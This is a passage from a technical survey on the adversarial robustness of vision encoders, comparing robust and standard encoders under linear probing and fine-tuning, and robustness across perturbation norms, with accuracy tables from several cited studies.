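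Changing fewer layers may preserve more detail. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) replaced the layers of a vision-language model with adversarially fine-tuned versions, starting from the input. The early layers provided most of the robustness. Replacing deeper layers too reduced clean accuracy, and on datasets not used for the fine-tuning it also reduced robust accuracy. The paper therefore recommends adjusting only the early layers. Another option is to train the encoder adversarially on diverse tasks. *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024) proves that this can help protect a later task with little data, provided a linear classifier on the same representation suits all the tasks.

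### Robust encoders on 12 new tasks

Salman and colleagues tested how useful robust encoders are for clean images. They trained convolutional networks of four sizes on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on each of 12 datasets. The table reports clean accuracies. The first two results columns show the best standard and best robust encoder for each dataset, and the last two compare a standard ResNet-50 with one trained at a budget of 3.

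| Dataset | Best standard | Best robust | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 79.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 57.9% | 79.4% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.0% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.9% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 75.4% |
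| Cars | 44.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 40.3% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 65.5% | 58.9% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 90.9% | 82.5% |
| Scenes | 56.0% | 58.8% | 54.7% | 49.3% |

The best robust encoder matched or beat the best standard one on every dataset, although robust training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. Fine-tuning the whole network gave a similar pattern with smaller differences.

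But most of these winning encoders were only slightly robust. The best budgets on the other datasets were about ten times smaller than on the two CIFAR datasets. A budget of 3 allows a change of about two grey levels per pixel value. At that budget, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 62.8%, and its probes were worse than the standard ones on nine of the 12 datasets. Robustness may not explain all of the gains. In the widest network, a budget of 0.01 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.8% to 89.9%. That budget allows a change of less than a hundredth of a grey level per value, so something else in the training probably differed.

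Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 turns each pixel into 49, which makes the ℓ2 distance between two images about seven times as large. To test this, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The more robust encoders then did better on the other datasets too. On pets, for example, a standard ResNet-50 reached 54.0% accuracy, and the one with a budget of 3 reached 69.4%. Robust encoders seem to help when the images lack fine detail, but strong robustness lowers accuracy when the task depends on that detail.

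### Adapting a standard encoder and a robust one

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, asked whether adversarial training on the new task can make up for a fragile encoder. They started from three versions of the transformer ViT-B/16: a standard ImageNet encoder, CLIP, and an ImageNet encoder trained on attacks of up to 4/255. They adapted each by training on adversarial images, changing only the linear head, the head and a few other weights, or all the weights. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

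| New data and what they trained | Standard | CLIP | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, linear head | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, head and biases | 31.2% | 32.1% | 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, LoRA | 47.7% | 41.0% | 56.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all weights | 50.5% | 45.3% | 51.6% |
| Caltech-256, linear head | 0.5% | 0.5% | 48.2% |
| Caltech-256, head and biases | 16.1% | 5.0% | 47.2% |
| Caltech-256, LoRA | 1.1% | 4.9% | 45.2% |
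| Caltech-256, all weights | 25.9% | 5.3% | 36.7% |

A linear probe on either ordinary encoder had almost no robust accuracy, even though it was trained on adversarial examples. CLIP's much larger training set did not help. Changing more weights worked better, at least on CIFAR-10, but the robust encoder did better still in every row.

Some of the low figures may be due to failed training. With LoRA on the standard encoder, clean accuracy on Caltech-256 was also only 1%, so the network had learned almost nothing. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) finds that adversarial training delays a standard encoder's adaptation to the new task, sometimes so much that it ends up close to random guessing. Varying the perturbation budget during training improved both accuracy and robustness, but it can't fix a linear probe, which leaves the encoder's features unchanged.

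A probe can inherit much of a robust encoder's smoothness without adversarial training. Hua and colleagues started with a robust Swin transformer and trained only on clean Caltech-256 images. The linear probe had 85.0% accuracy on clean images and 47.1% under attack. Fine-tuning all the weights raised clean accuracy to 87.9%, but accuracy under attack was only 0.2%. Nern and colleagues also compared probing with fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning can destroy an encoder's robustness.

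Hua and colleagues combine the two approaches. They first train a linear head on adversarial images with the encoder frozen, then use it as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. This raised average accuracy under AutoAttack across five datasets to 57.0%, from 48.3% when fine-tuning started with a random head. Most of the gain came from photographs of dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. The linear probe alone also reached 73.5% there, so fine-tuning added nothing. These photographs come from ImageNet, so they are an unusually easy test for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 1.4 points.

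The inherited robustness was also limited to roughly the perturbation budget used in pretraining. The probe that scored 73.5% on dog breeds at 4/255 fell to 30.9% at 8/255, behind several methods that had changed the encoder. Zhao (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, notes that high robustness on a new task still requires adversarial training during fine-tuning, which can take up to ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

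Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024), in *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, doubt that robustness transfers directly. They fine-tuned supervised and self-supervised encoders on 12 tasks with different amounts of data, and attribute the gains in robustness to higher clean accuracy. Higher clean accuracy can raise robust accuracy because an image counts as robustly classified only if the classifier also labels the clean version correctly. But it can't explain Hua and colleagues' result for Swin, where the probe was far more robust than the fine-tuned network despite slightly lower clean accuracy. The two findings are compatible if a frozen encoder passes on its smoothness and fine-tuning removes most of it.

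### Rotations, patches and other norms

All of this concerns small changes to pixel values. The output of an encoder with a small ℓ2 constant can still change a lot when an image is rotated or shifted, because these changes are large in the ℓ2 norm. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, shifting a 224 × 224 image by one pixel changes it by an ℓ2 length of about 19, more than the 12.2 that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels can change the image by up to 87. For an encoder with L = 1 and a probe with a margin of 2.5, the certified radius is 2.5, which is too small to cover the shift or the patch.

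Robustness to one kind of attack can also fail to carry over to another that is equally hard to see. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on many. The table compares training on ℓ2 attacks with training on ℓ∞ attacks, without the penalty the paper adds.

| Attack in the test | Trained on ℓ2 | Trained on ℓ∞ |
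|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 84.5% |
| ℓ2 | 84.0% | 81.7% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.6% | 58.4% |
| Small spatial distortions | 5.3% | 43.5% |
| Changes of colour | 33.9% | 67.8% |
| Kaleidoscope patterns | 12.8% | 30.8% |
| Every attack tested | 0.5% | 13.2% |

The classifier trained on ℓ2 attacks lost only six points of accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, but nearly all its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and spatial distortions. The last row gives the share of images on which a classifier withstood all 12 attacks, which was low for both classifiers. These networks were trained end to end, but a frozen encoder trained against one norm is no better protected against the others.

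The sizes of the budgets may explain part of the asymmetry between the two norms. On a 32 × 32 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.7, more than three times the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) therefore trains with ℓ∞ attacks but tests with several norms and with common changes such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. One test uses an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes. Within that budget, an attacker could turn 25 black pixels white, which an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 would never allow.
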